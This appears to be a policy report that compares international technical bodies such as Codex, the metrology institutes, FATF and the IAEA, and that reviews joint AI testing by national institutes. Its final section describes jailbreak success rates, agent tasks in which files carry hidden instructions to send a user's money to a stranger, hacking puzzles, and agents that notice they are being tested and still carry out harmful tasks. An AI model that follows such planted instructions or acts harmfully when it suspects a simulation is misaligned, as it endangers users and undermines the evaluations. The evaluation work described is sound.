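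Much of the deadlock was about trade. Codex standards are voluntary, but under World Trade Organization rules a country that wants stricter limits on imports must justify them scientifically. As Agri-Pulse's *Codex approves prescribed ractopamine levels in beef and pork* (2012) explains, a Codex limit would make it easier for exporters such as the United States to challenge other countries' bans. Governments that might otherwise have ignored a voluntary standard had good reason to block this one.

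Some of the disagreement was scientific. The Codex experts had based their acceptable intake on a study of six men, a sample that European scientists considered too small. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) cites the EU food safety authority's conclusion that there were not enough data to propose limits or rule out a risk to health.

In July 2012 the commission finally voted on the limits. The National Health Federation's *Codex Votes for Profit and Allows Ractopamine in Meat* (2012), a hostile eyewitness account by a campaign group, reports that the United States, Costa Rica and Brazil insisted on a vote and that governments cast secret ballots. The limits passed by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed.

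The vote set the international standard but did not change what the biggest opponents did. The EU kept its ban, including on imported meat, and eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012) lists China, Russia and India among the other opponents. China also kept its ban. In a January 2020 trade agreement with the United States, it promised to assess the drug's risks in consultation with American experts but did not promise to allow it.

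The separation did protect the experts, who went on assessing ractopamine while governments were deadlocked. The deadlock also didn't stop the commission's other work. It adopted more than 20 new standards at the same 2012 session, according to the USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). But governments are less likely to accept expert findings when their own experts disagree. An AI expert committee could estimate how much a model helps an amateur to make a weapon, and leave governments to decide how much help is too much. The United States, China and Britain could each respond with a different estimate from their own testers.

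### Measurement: institutes check one another

Measurement institutes also reach different results, but they have a routine for handling the differences. Most industrial countries have a national metrology institute, which keeps the country's most accurate standards for quantities such as mass, length and time. Laboratories check their instruments against these standards, so a buyer who relies on a foreign certificate in effect relies on a foreign institute.

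The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) is a group of scientists that supervises work under the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty. In October 1999, directors of measurement institutes from 38 countries and two international organisations signed the committee's *Mutual Recognition of National Measurement Standards* (1999). They promised to recognise one another's standards and certificates if each institute regularly showed how good its measurements were.

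National metrology institutes mainly use *key comparisons* to show how closely their measurements agree. One institute, the pilot, chooses a stable object such as a steel weight and sends it round the others. Each institute measures it with its own equipment and reports a value and an uncertainty to the pilot, without seeing anyone else's result. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks the institute to check its arithmetic, but doesn't reveal whether the value is too high or low, or by how much. If the institute finds no mistake, the result stands. The pilot then calculates a reference value and publishes how far each institute's value is from it, known as the institute's *degree of equivalence*.

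Suppose three institutes measure a weight of roughly one kilogram. The table gives their results in micrograms above exactly one kilogram.

| Institute | Result | Standard uncertainty | Difference from reference value | 95% uncertainty of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | −10 | ±15 |
| B | 25 | 10 | −5 | ±15 |
| C | 90 | 20 | +60 | ±38 |

Pilots often use an average that weights each result by one over the square of its uncertainty, so more precise results count more. C's uncertainty is twice that of A or B, so A and B each count four times as much as C. The reference value is (4 × 20 + 4 × 25 + 90) / 9 = 30. A and B differ from it by less than their uncertainties allow. C differs by 60, well above its limit of 38, so it has probably overlooked a source of error. It can look for the error or report a larger uncertainty.

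C might still be right, because A and B could share a mistake. The reference value is only the participants' best joint estimate. The pilot does not know the correct answer, unlike the laboratory that prepares the samples for an OPCW test.

Regional groups of institutes run their own comparisons and link them to the worldwide reference value without changing it. According to the guidelines in BIPM's *CIPM MRA-G-11*, a regional result has the same status as a worldwide one. If the experts decide that a single reference value would not make technical sense, they publish the differences between pairs of institutes' results instead.

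Each institute also publishes a list of what it can measure and how precisely, after colleagues from other institutes review its claims. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016) counted almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 entries in these lists. Anyone can read the entries and the comparison results, with the participants' names, in a free database. BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) reported that 258 institutes were covered.

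The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) has only about 70 staff. It maintains the database, helps coordinate the work and runs some comparisons in its own laboratories. The national institutes do most of the measuring and pay for it themselves, so the system could grow without a large international budget.

American, Chinese and Russian institutes all take part in the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement. They have a commercial reason to, because exporters can avoid paying for the same test twice if foreign buyers trust their certificates. *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*, from Ireland's standards body, NSAI, lists a "secure technical foundation" for trade agreements among the arrangement's aims. Governments also give up little politically by taking part. A comparison of steel weights shows how well an institute measures mass, which the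 institute usually wants to advertise anyway, and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a government has broken a promise.

These advantages depend on everyone accepting the same kilogram. AI testers have no agreed unit of hacking ability.

### Money laundering: peer review and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) asks much more of governments, since it reviews their laws and publicly names those that fall short. The G7 governments set it up at their 1989 summit, with 16 members, to fight the laundering of drug money. It has no founding treaty, and its *Mandate* (2019) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. Like the test-ban commission in Vienna, the FATF began as a temporary body, and its mandate became open-ended only in 2020.

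In 1990 the Task Force published 40 recommendations for national laws, and later extended them to the financing of terrorism. Its membership has grown to about 40, including the United States, China and India. Nine regional bodies apply the same recommendations to other countries, bringing the total to more than 200 economies (Zerden, 2022, *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*).

The FATF secretariat is about as small as the one in Sèvres. AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year* reports 71 staff, some on loan. They work at the OECD's headquarters in Paris and take instructions from a president whom the members choose. The plenary, the members' assembly, decides by consensus. Formally, the staff therefore have very little autonomy.

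Member governments supply much of the expertise. About once a decade, a team of reviewers reads a country's laws, visits to see whether they work, and rates both the laws and their effectiveness. The government can respond to the draft report before the plenary discusses and publishes it. A country with enough failing ratings becomes eligible for listing and has some time to improve. If it does too little, the Task Force puts it on the *grey list*, which is for countries that have agreed to a plan to fix serious weaknesses. The *blacklist*, for the worst cases, contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

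Because ratings trigger the listing process, friendly governments have less room to protect a country, though the plenary still makes the final decision. The political scientist Julia Morse, whose book Zerden reviews, found that the listed countries included at least 18 official American allies. In October 2026 the plenary also adopted a review of the United States, to be published in December.

Banks must judge which customers are risky, and regulators fine them heavily for getting it wrong. Many banks therefore treat a country's place on the grey list as a warning, and payments to and from the country become slower and more expensive. They do this even though the list does not order them to do anything. *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that American banks, for example, do not have to make extra checks on every customer with links to a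 listed country. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) describes the banks' response as the main source of the Task Force's power. In Thailand and the Philippines, local bankers who were losing business pressed their governments for new laws.

### What the lists have changed

Laws changed quickly after the current listing process began in 2010. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse reported that about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009, and more than 100 had them by 2015. Almost all listed countries had such a law after 60 months, compared with about 25% of unlisted ones. Germany and Brazil, which the Task Force had not listed, were slower to adopt one than many listed countries.

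This is strong evidence that listing changes laws, but weaker evidence that banks are the reason. A listed country usually has to fix its laws to get off the list, and its government may want to do so out of embarrassment alone.

Researchers disagree about how much money listed countries lose. Morse estimated that flows into their banks from abroad fell by 15–16%, but missing data limited the calculation to ten listed countries. When other researchers reran it with 47 listed countries, the estimated fall was only 2–3%, small enough to be due to chance. Another study, of international payment messages, found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments but sent about as many as before.

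Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated a much larger effect. Across 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, they found that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP when a country was gray-listed. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list.

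The estimates differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the listing from what banks had already done during the review. Their smaller estimate seems more believable, since a country with failing institutions may lose investors for many reasons. Listing probably costs countries money, but nobody has shown convincingly how much. This uncertainty may matter little to the Task Force, because a finance minister who expects a large loss will change the law whether or not the loss would have happened.

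It is even less clear whether the new laws reduce crime. Zerden regrets that Morse's book does not test this, and Morse has called it a crucial question for further study. Terrorist attacks tend to fall after a country adopts a comprehensive law, but those countries may have stepped up policing at the same time. Researchers lack good data on how much money laundering takes place. The same could happen with AI. If reviewers rated countries on whether they had a testing law, governments would have good reason to pass one and less reason to find skilled testers.

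### Bias and harm to poor countries

Most countries had no part in writing the recommendations but face listing if they fall short. After changes in February, June and October 2026, the grey list had 18 entries, including Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen but no G7 country. Rich countries may have better controls, but ratings of controls do not measure how much dirty money passes through a country. Morse points out that if even 1% of the money in the American financial system came from crime, the total would be enormous. A small island state with little financial crime might reasonably prefer to spend its money on something else.

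Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Some Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one, which can charge more, and for a time Vanuatu and Nauru had none. Stricter capital rules also contributed to the banks' departure, so the lists are only part of the cause.

The Task Force has accepted some of this criticism. FATF (2024) announced that it would normally leave the least developed countries out of the listing process unless they posed a significant risk, and would give those that entered it more time. It expected the change to halve the number of countries with weak administrations listed in the next round. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that the Task Force's president said at the October 2026 plenary that reviewers had rated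 effectiveness as low for 84% of the results they assessed in the least developed countries. Leaving most of these countries off the list spares them the harm of being listed but does not correct their weaknesses.

Ukraine complains that the Task Force is too lenient with Russia, a powerful country. The members suspended Russia in 2023 after it invaded Ukraine, but they have not put it on either list, despite Ukrainian requests. Мінфін's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026), from a Ukrainian financial news site, notes that the February plenary again took no action. The consensus rule may explain this, since China is a member and could block a listing. But the lists are supposed to measure financial controls, and listing Russia to punish it for the war would make them less credible as a technical judgement.

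### What each arrangement needed from governments

Codex needed governments to let experts answer a scientific question separately from the decision about what to allow, which governments could do even while disagreeing about that decision. Governments probably disagree less about whether an AI model can break into a network than about whether a company should be free to release it.

The measurement institutes already had the shared reference they needed in the kilogram, the metre and the second, so ministers could leave the work to institute directors. National AI testing institutes could compare results in the same way without waiting for a treaty, but they would first have to agree on what to measure and how.

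The Task Force relied on the few governments with the largest financial centres to agree on rules and make their banks take risk seriously. Other countries then had little choice but to follow. Some researchers want to copy this arrangement for AI, but that would be hard to do over American objections, because much of the money behind the leading developers is American. Countries listed for weak AI testing would have little to fear if American investors and customers ignored the list.

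Commercial interest could also support testing, as it does measurement. A developer that has to satisfy ten governments separately faces ten sets of tests and ten requests for access to a secret model. If the governments accepted one set of results, the developer would have its own reason to cooperate with an international staff.

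## Case histories of failure: pressure, lost funding and refused access

Case histories can make technical staff seem more resilient than they are, because bodies that still work are easier to study than ones that broke down. The World Bank, UNESCO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) all had skilled staff and written mandates. But some of the Bank's staff altered results under pressure from managers, UNESCO lost its largest contributor, and the IAEA's inspectors lost access to most of Iran's nuclear sites.

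### Pressure on results: the Doing Business ranking

The World Bank used to publish *Doing Business*, an annual report that ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. About 60 staff and consultants sent experts in each country questionnaires on ten topics, such as paying taxes and getting credit. They turned the answers into some 490,000 data points a year, according to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit. Three layers of reviewers on the team were supposed to approve the scores before a draft went to the rest of the Bank for comment. The team then made late corrections and published the ranking.

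China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and Chinese officials complained to the Bank's leaders that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China fell to 85th. The team had already approved the report for printing when aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked how China would score if Hong Kong's data were included.

*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by outside lawyers the Bank had hired, reconstructs what happened next. Adding Hong Kong would have lifted China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores would have lifted other countries too. The team's leaders then looked for scores that they could change with some justification.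 One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about its effect, and no other country had the same law, so a new score would not affect any other country's. This and two more changes, on starting a business and paying taxes, raised China's score by nearly a point and returned it to 78th.

In the 2020 edition, staff also raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan as the most improved country. This changed the data, but not the rank, of the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax system. Staff also left out three of Azerbaijan's reforms that the team had checked and thought genuine. The Bank corrected all four countries' data in December 2020, as Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports.

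Machen and colleagues blamed managers for the changes. They found that the pressure in China's case came from Kim's aides, presumably on his instructions, and from Georgieva and an adviser, Simeon Djankov. The Bank was then asking governments for more capital, and its leaders expected China to play a key part. The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of doing anything improper. They mainly blamed the 2020 changes on Djankov, by then a director in the Bank's research department.

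Those named disputed much of this. Kim suggested that aides might have mistaken a request for information for an instruction, and the investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered the changes. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 report and defended the treatment of Azerbaijan as correct. Georgieva (2021), in *Statement by IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva*, disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her. By then she headed the IMF, and its board kept her on after concluding that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role (MercoPress, 2021). Her part remains in dispute, but the Bank accepts that the published data were wrong.

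The team's internal checks did little to stop staff from altering the data. In 37% of cases, reviewers had not recorded all three approvals before the draft of the 2018 edition was circulated within the Bank. That figure had fallen to 0.05% by the 2020 edition, but staff still altered the data. Five of the nine irregularities they later reported had passed all three layers of review, and it is hard for reviewers to refuse a change demanded by the manager they work for.

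The auditors interviewed 15 team members, of whom nine reported pressure to manipulate data and eight said they had done so. Many feared retaliation. Some could have lost the right to stay in the United States if the Bank had not renewed their short-term contracts. The Bank also sold advice to governments, including on how to improve their rankings, so it had a financial interest in its customers' rankings rising. An AI testing body that sold safety advice to developers would have the same conflict of interest.

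The Bank closed the ranking on 16 September 2021, the day it released the investigation, saying that "trust in the research of the World Bank Group is vital" (World Bank, 2021). It announced a successor that December, which the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, dismissed as a rebranding in *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated* (2021). The successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024. It scores countries by topic, with no overall ranking, and publishes detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. This should make tampering easier to spot, though a manager could still pressure whoever enters the original answers.

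The most useful safeguard would have been to keep the results from managers until they were final. Machen and colleagues recommended considering this, along with regular outside audits. Measurement institutes from rival countries have successfully used a similar rule for years, comparing weights without seeing one another's results, although few political leaders care about those results.

### Lost funding: UNESCO and the American withdrawals

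The Bank's leaders had worried that a major shareholder would reduce its commitment. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, lost its largest contributor's funding over a decision its staff did not make. On 31 October 2011 its member governments voted by 107 to 14 to admit Palestine. American laws from the early 1990s forbid payments to a UN agency that admits Palestine, so the United States, which owed 22% of the regular budget, stopped paying. For 2014–15 governments approved a budget of $653 million but a spending plan of $507 million, about 22% less.

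The United States lost its vote at UNESCO in 2013, left at the end of 2018 and returned in 2023 owing about $619 million. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

If a country that pays 22% of the dues leaves, the others have to pay 28% more to keep the budget the same (22/78). If the country that leaves pays 10%, the others have to pay 11% more (10/90). A cap on any one country's share would have made this increase smaller, but everyone else would have paid higher dues from the start.

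UNESCO reduced its dependence in another way, by raising more voluntary money. By 2025 it put the American share at 8% of its total budget and said it was not planning layoffs. This is encouraging, but the fall from 22% to 8% overstates the change, because the first figure is a share of regular dues only and the second is a share of all income. Voluntary money also gives donors more say over the work. An AI testing staff might find plenty of donors for hacking tests but none for repeating last year's tests to check the results.

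The World Health Organization had only a year to prepare for the American withdrawal, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose 2,371 of its 9,401 posts by the middle of 2026. The American withdrawal explains only part of these cuts, because other donors were also reducing aid.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 other organisations, 31 of them in the UN system. Most are not technical bodies that test or measure, but the list includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, its counterpart for biodiversity and the International Renewable Energy Agency. The climate panel had already lost some American help in February 2025, when NASA ended its contract for the team supporting the panel's work on cutting emissions and American officials stayed away from a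 planning meeting in China. But the panel's authors are unpaid volunteers, and American universities organised their own route for nominating scientists, so the panel did not lose all of its American experts.

Trump did not include the IAEA on his list of organizations to leave. The United States wants inspectors in Iran, and a government is less likely to leave a body whose findings it needs. The measurement institutes are protected in a different way, because each pays for its own work. If one left, the others would lose a partner but could keep working. This protection is untested, since no country as large as the United States has yet withdrawn.

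### Refused access: nuclear inspectors in Iran

The IAEA checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare what they have and where, and inspectors visit to measure it. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board of 35 governments found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June.

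The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes how the inspectors then lost access. They stopped work when the bombing began, and the agency withdrew them for their safety. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume cooperation, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the agency's board demanded more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September.

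The inspectors can still say some things about Iran's programme, but very little about its uranium.

| Question | What the IAEA could report in 2026 |
|---|---|
| How much enriched uranium did Iran have when the bombing began? | About 9,875 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60% |
| How much is left, and where is it? | Unknown |
| Is Iran still enriching uranium? | Unknown |
| How many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, does Iran have? | Unknown. Inspectors have not seen the workshops since February 2021 |
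| What is happening at the bombed sites? | Satellite images show damage, and early in 2026 they showed regular traffic at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan |

The first answer is fairly reliable, because inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%. If Iran enriched that stock further, it would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the agency's measure, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes more than 200 kg of the stock remains at one site. In October its head, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

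The agency says it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no nuclear material, which is different from finding that Iran has diverted some. Inspectors may struggle to settle the question even if they return. If they found 400 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%, the missing 41 kg could be under rubble or in a secret store, and after 18 months without checks they would have trouble telling which.

Iran says the IAEA's reports serve Iran's enemies. Its mission in Vienna accused the agency of "politically influenced reporting", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks as one reason for suspending cooperation.

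On the day the bombing began, Grossi had in fact told the board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and that armed attacks on peaceful ones violate international law. A few days later he said inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend the inspection agreement under any circumstances.

The timing of the June 2025 finding makes Iran's suspicion understandable, but inspectors had been investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites for years before the war. As with nuclear test monitoring, staff reported the facts and governments judged them, in this case through the board, but this separation did not protect the staff. Their position became harder when the United States, which had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, joined Britain, France and Germany in proposing that the board report Iran to the Security Council.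 The board agreed on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because both countries can veto its decisions.

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the board that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Farrey (2026) replied for the four Western governments, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, that the agency saw no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. Damage cannot fully explain the lack of access, because 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped the June 2025 strikes, yet inspectors have seen only Bushehr since February. Fear of another attack might fully explain it. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*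 (2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat.

Grossi has asked for "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A deputy foreign minister answered that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling".

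Stronger inspection rights would have helped only up to a point. Many countries have accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and makes it easier to investigate a suspected secret site. Baker found that inspectors working under the older rules alone repeatedly missed secret facilities, but knew of no major failure where the protocol applied. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, and it has also kept inspectors out of its declared sites, which even the older rules oblige it to open to them.

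Evidence that inspectors can collect without permission would have been more useful. The test-ban network, for example, recorded North Korea's explosions from outside the country. In Iran, the IAEA has satellite images, which can show a lorry at the tunnel entrance in Isfahan but not what it is carrying.

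## Observation: joint AI testing by national institutes

AI testers can learn little about a company's secret models without access to them, just as nuclear inspectors can learn little about uranium in a tunnel they are barred from entering. But testers can practise on models that anyone may download. National testing institutes have practised together in this way since 2024, through a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the evaluation network).

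### Ten members and no staff

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Germany belongs only through the EU, though that may change. Wählisch (2026) explains in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the German government decided in June 2026 to create its own institute but has yet to settle many questions about what it will do.

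The network has no permanent staff. Employees of the national institutes do the work, and one member acts as coordinator. Britain took over that role at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. At the same time, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, which had been the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* reports. The Trump administration had removed the word from the American institute's name earlier in 2025. In May 2026 it also removed the word from the name of the institute's industry consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

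Governments and other funders pledged more than $11 million at the network's first meeting, MeriTalk reported, but the money was for research on AI-generated content, not for running the network. Britain is the coordinator for 2026. The network still had ten members when it met in Seoul in July, and the UK AI Security Institute's account of that meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), mentions neither a coordinator for 2027 nor a common budget.

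*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) calls the network one of the most tangible policy innovations from the international AI summits. The three joint testing exercises of 2024 and 2025 are the best evidence for this view.

### November 2024: one model, three sets of scores

In the autumn of 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for download. They chose easy public tests because they wanted to compare their methods, not to learn anything new about the model. One was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points.

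The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* traces the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on how much the model could write. A model that runs out of space before stating its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning was right. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

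The second test, SQuAD 2.0, consists of questions about short passages, some of which do not contain the answer. For this test, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions.

| Institute | Maths score after correction (%) | Reading score (F1, %) | Set-up for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
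| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

F1 combines precision (the share of the words in an answer that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct words that the answer includes). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the correct answer has two words and the model gives both plus two extra words, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1, and its F1 is about 0.67.

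The American reading score was 9.4 points higher than the British one because the American team had done more elicitation. Neither team had made a mistake. If the two governments had been arguing about whether the model was dangerous, each could have honestly published the score that suited it. The testers' remedy was to record every choice and report the range of scores that different instructions produced.

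The AI institutes settled the maths discrepancy less strictly than measurement institutes would have, because they could see everyone's outputs while they looked for the fault. They found a real fault, but people tend to stop looking for errors once the numbers match, so agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than independent agreement.

The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. Since the team had written its worked examples in English for every language, the test itself may have caused some of the gap.

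### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes wanted to know whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin or Telugu. The members' full report followed in June 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

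The institutes divided the work by language. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran the tests, and each institute graded answers in languages its staff could read. Australia took Mandarin, and Canada took Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Japan and Australia also ran the models themselves to see whether different computing set-ups changed the results. The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both free to download. The write-up labels them A and B without disclosing which is which.

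On average, human graders found 85.1% of Model A's answers acceptable and 73.7% of Model B's. Most languages scored slightly below English. The models were weakest against jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. In Japan's own run, such attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

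A third AI model also graded every answer, since people cannot read them all when tests get larger. Its verdicts differed from the human ones in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu ones. More seriously, in the 800 answers for which Japan's team published a full breakdown, the AI grader accepted 59 of the 111 that human graders had rejected, and it never rejected one that they had accepted. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice anyway.

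The human graders had difficulties too. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Many graders could see the AI's verdict while making their own, which may have inflated their agreement with it. Even so, over 80% of the differences between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, not from the graders.

Translation changed some of the tests. One prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy", which made the request sound innocent. Another prompt was about getting round the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian grader pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer would be legal there. An international staff could correct the Malay, but the Eliot prompt has no single right answer until somebody decides which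 country's law applies.

### July 2025: agents

The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, with Singapore leading tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading tests of hacking ability.

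For the first part, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group consisted of harmless tasks that were easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of messages when one contains a password.

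The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These figures measure competence as well as safety. An agent given an innocent task failed if it did something harmful, refused, or could not work the tools, and in English about 30% of the innocent tasks went wrong in execution. Incompetence may also have raised some scores. With hidden instructions, both models scored better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian testers suspected that the models were too clumsy in Farsi to follow the instructions. The testers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

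Translators now had to deal with computer code as well as prose. If they changed a name in the task but not in the tool that looked it up, the tool failed. The agents sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation, and a few went ahead with a harmful task while warning against doing it in the real world. AI graders were less reliable than before. One disagreed with human graders in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%.

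For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two downloadable models on two sets of puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking a code or getting into a computer. They gave each model ten attempts per puzzle and then varied the settings. The choice of puzzles made by far the biggest difference to the results. In one group of runs, the better model solved 67.5% of the puzzles in the easier set and 10.5% in the harder one. Doubling the amount of text a model could produce made almost no difference. Neither did changing the instructions or taking away one tool, since the models found another way to run their programs without it.

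The results depended a good deal on chance. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 39 on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did the same on 45. A team that allowed only one attempt per puzzle could easily have reported that a model lacked an ability it had.

Some of the failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle gave the name of a file as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test computer in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The agents could still have solved these puzzles by another route, but the scores probably understate what they could do. The report's summary also mixes up the two models when it describes what happened as the testers made their output more random. The detailed results show that one model got worse and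 the other hardly changed, and the summary swaps them.

Neither the second nor the third write-up lists the United States among the participants, although the British-led hacking tests used code from the American institute. The change of president in January 2025 cannot fully explain the absence, because the members presented the second exercise only three weeks after the inauguration and must have begun the translations earlier.

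The first exercise is the only one that closely resembles an interlaboratory comparison, in which several laboratories measure the same thing to find and explain their differences. In the second exercise and the fraud tests of the third, Singapore ran most of the tests and the other institutes mainly graded. For the hacking tests, the institutes divided the settings among themselves. Dividing the work was a sensible use of scarce staff, but it provides less evidence on whether rival laboratories would get the same result.

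### What the members could agree on

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Testers should:

- decide what a test is for before they run it
- describe their methods so that others can repeat them
- match the set-up to the aim, which may be to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance
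- check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each test separately
- explain the main findings to people who are not specialists
- state the uncertainty and make sure the results hold outside the test
- consider different languages and cultures

Several points follow directly from the joint exercises. Applying the third could have prevented an argument over the reading scores, and applying the fourth would have caught the misnamed file.

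The members left five questions open: whether a test should start from a theory of how an ability could cause harm, what to test first when money and time are short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. So they agreed on how to carry out a test but not on which dangers to test for or who may see the results. None of the eight points obliges a government to test anything or defines which scores are dangerous.

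By July, individual institutes had published papers on three of the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems and France about priorities. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help people build weapons or break into computers. Letting one member publish under its own name is useful because it doesn't require consensus, and the others can learn from the paper without approving it.

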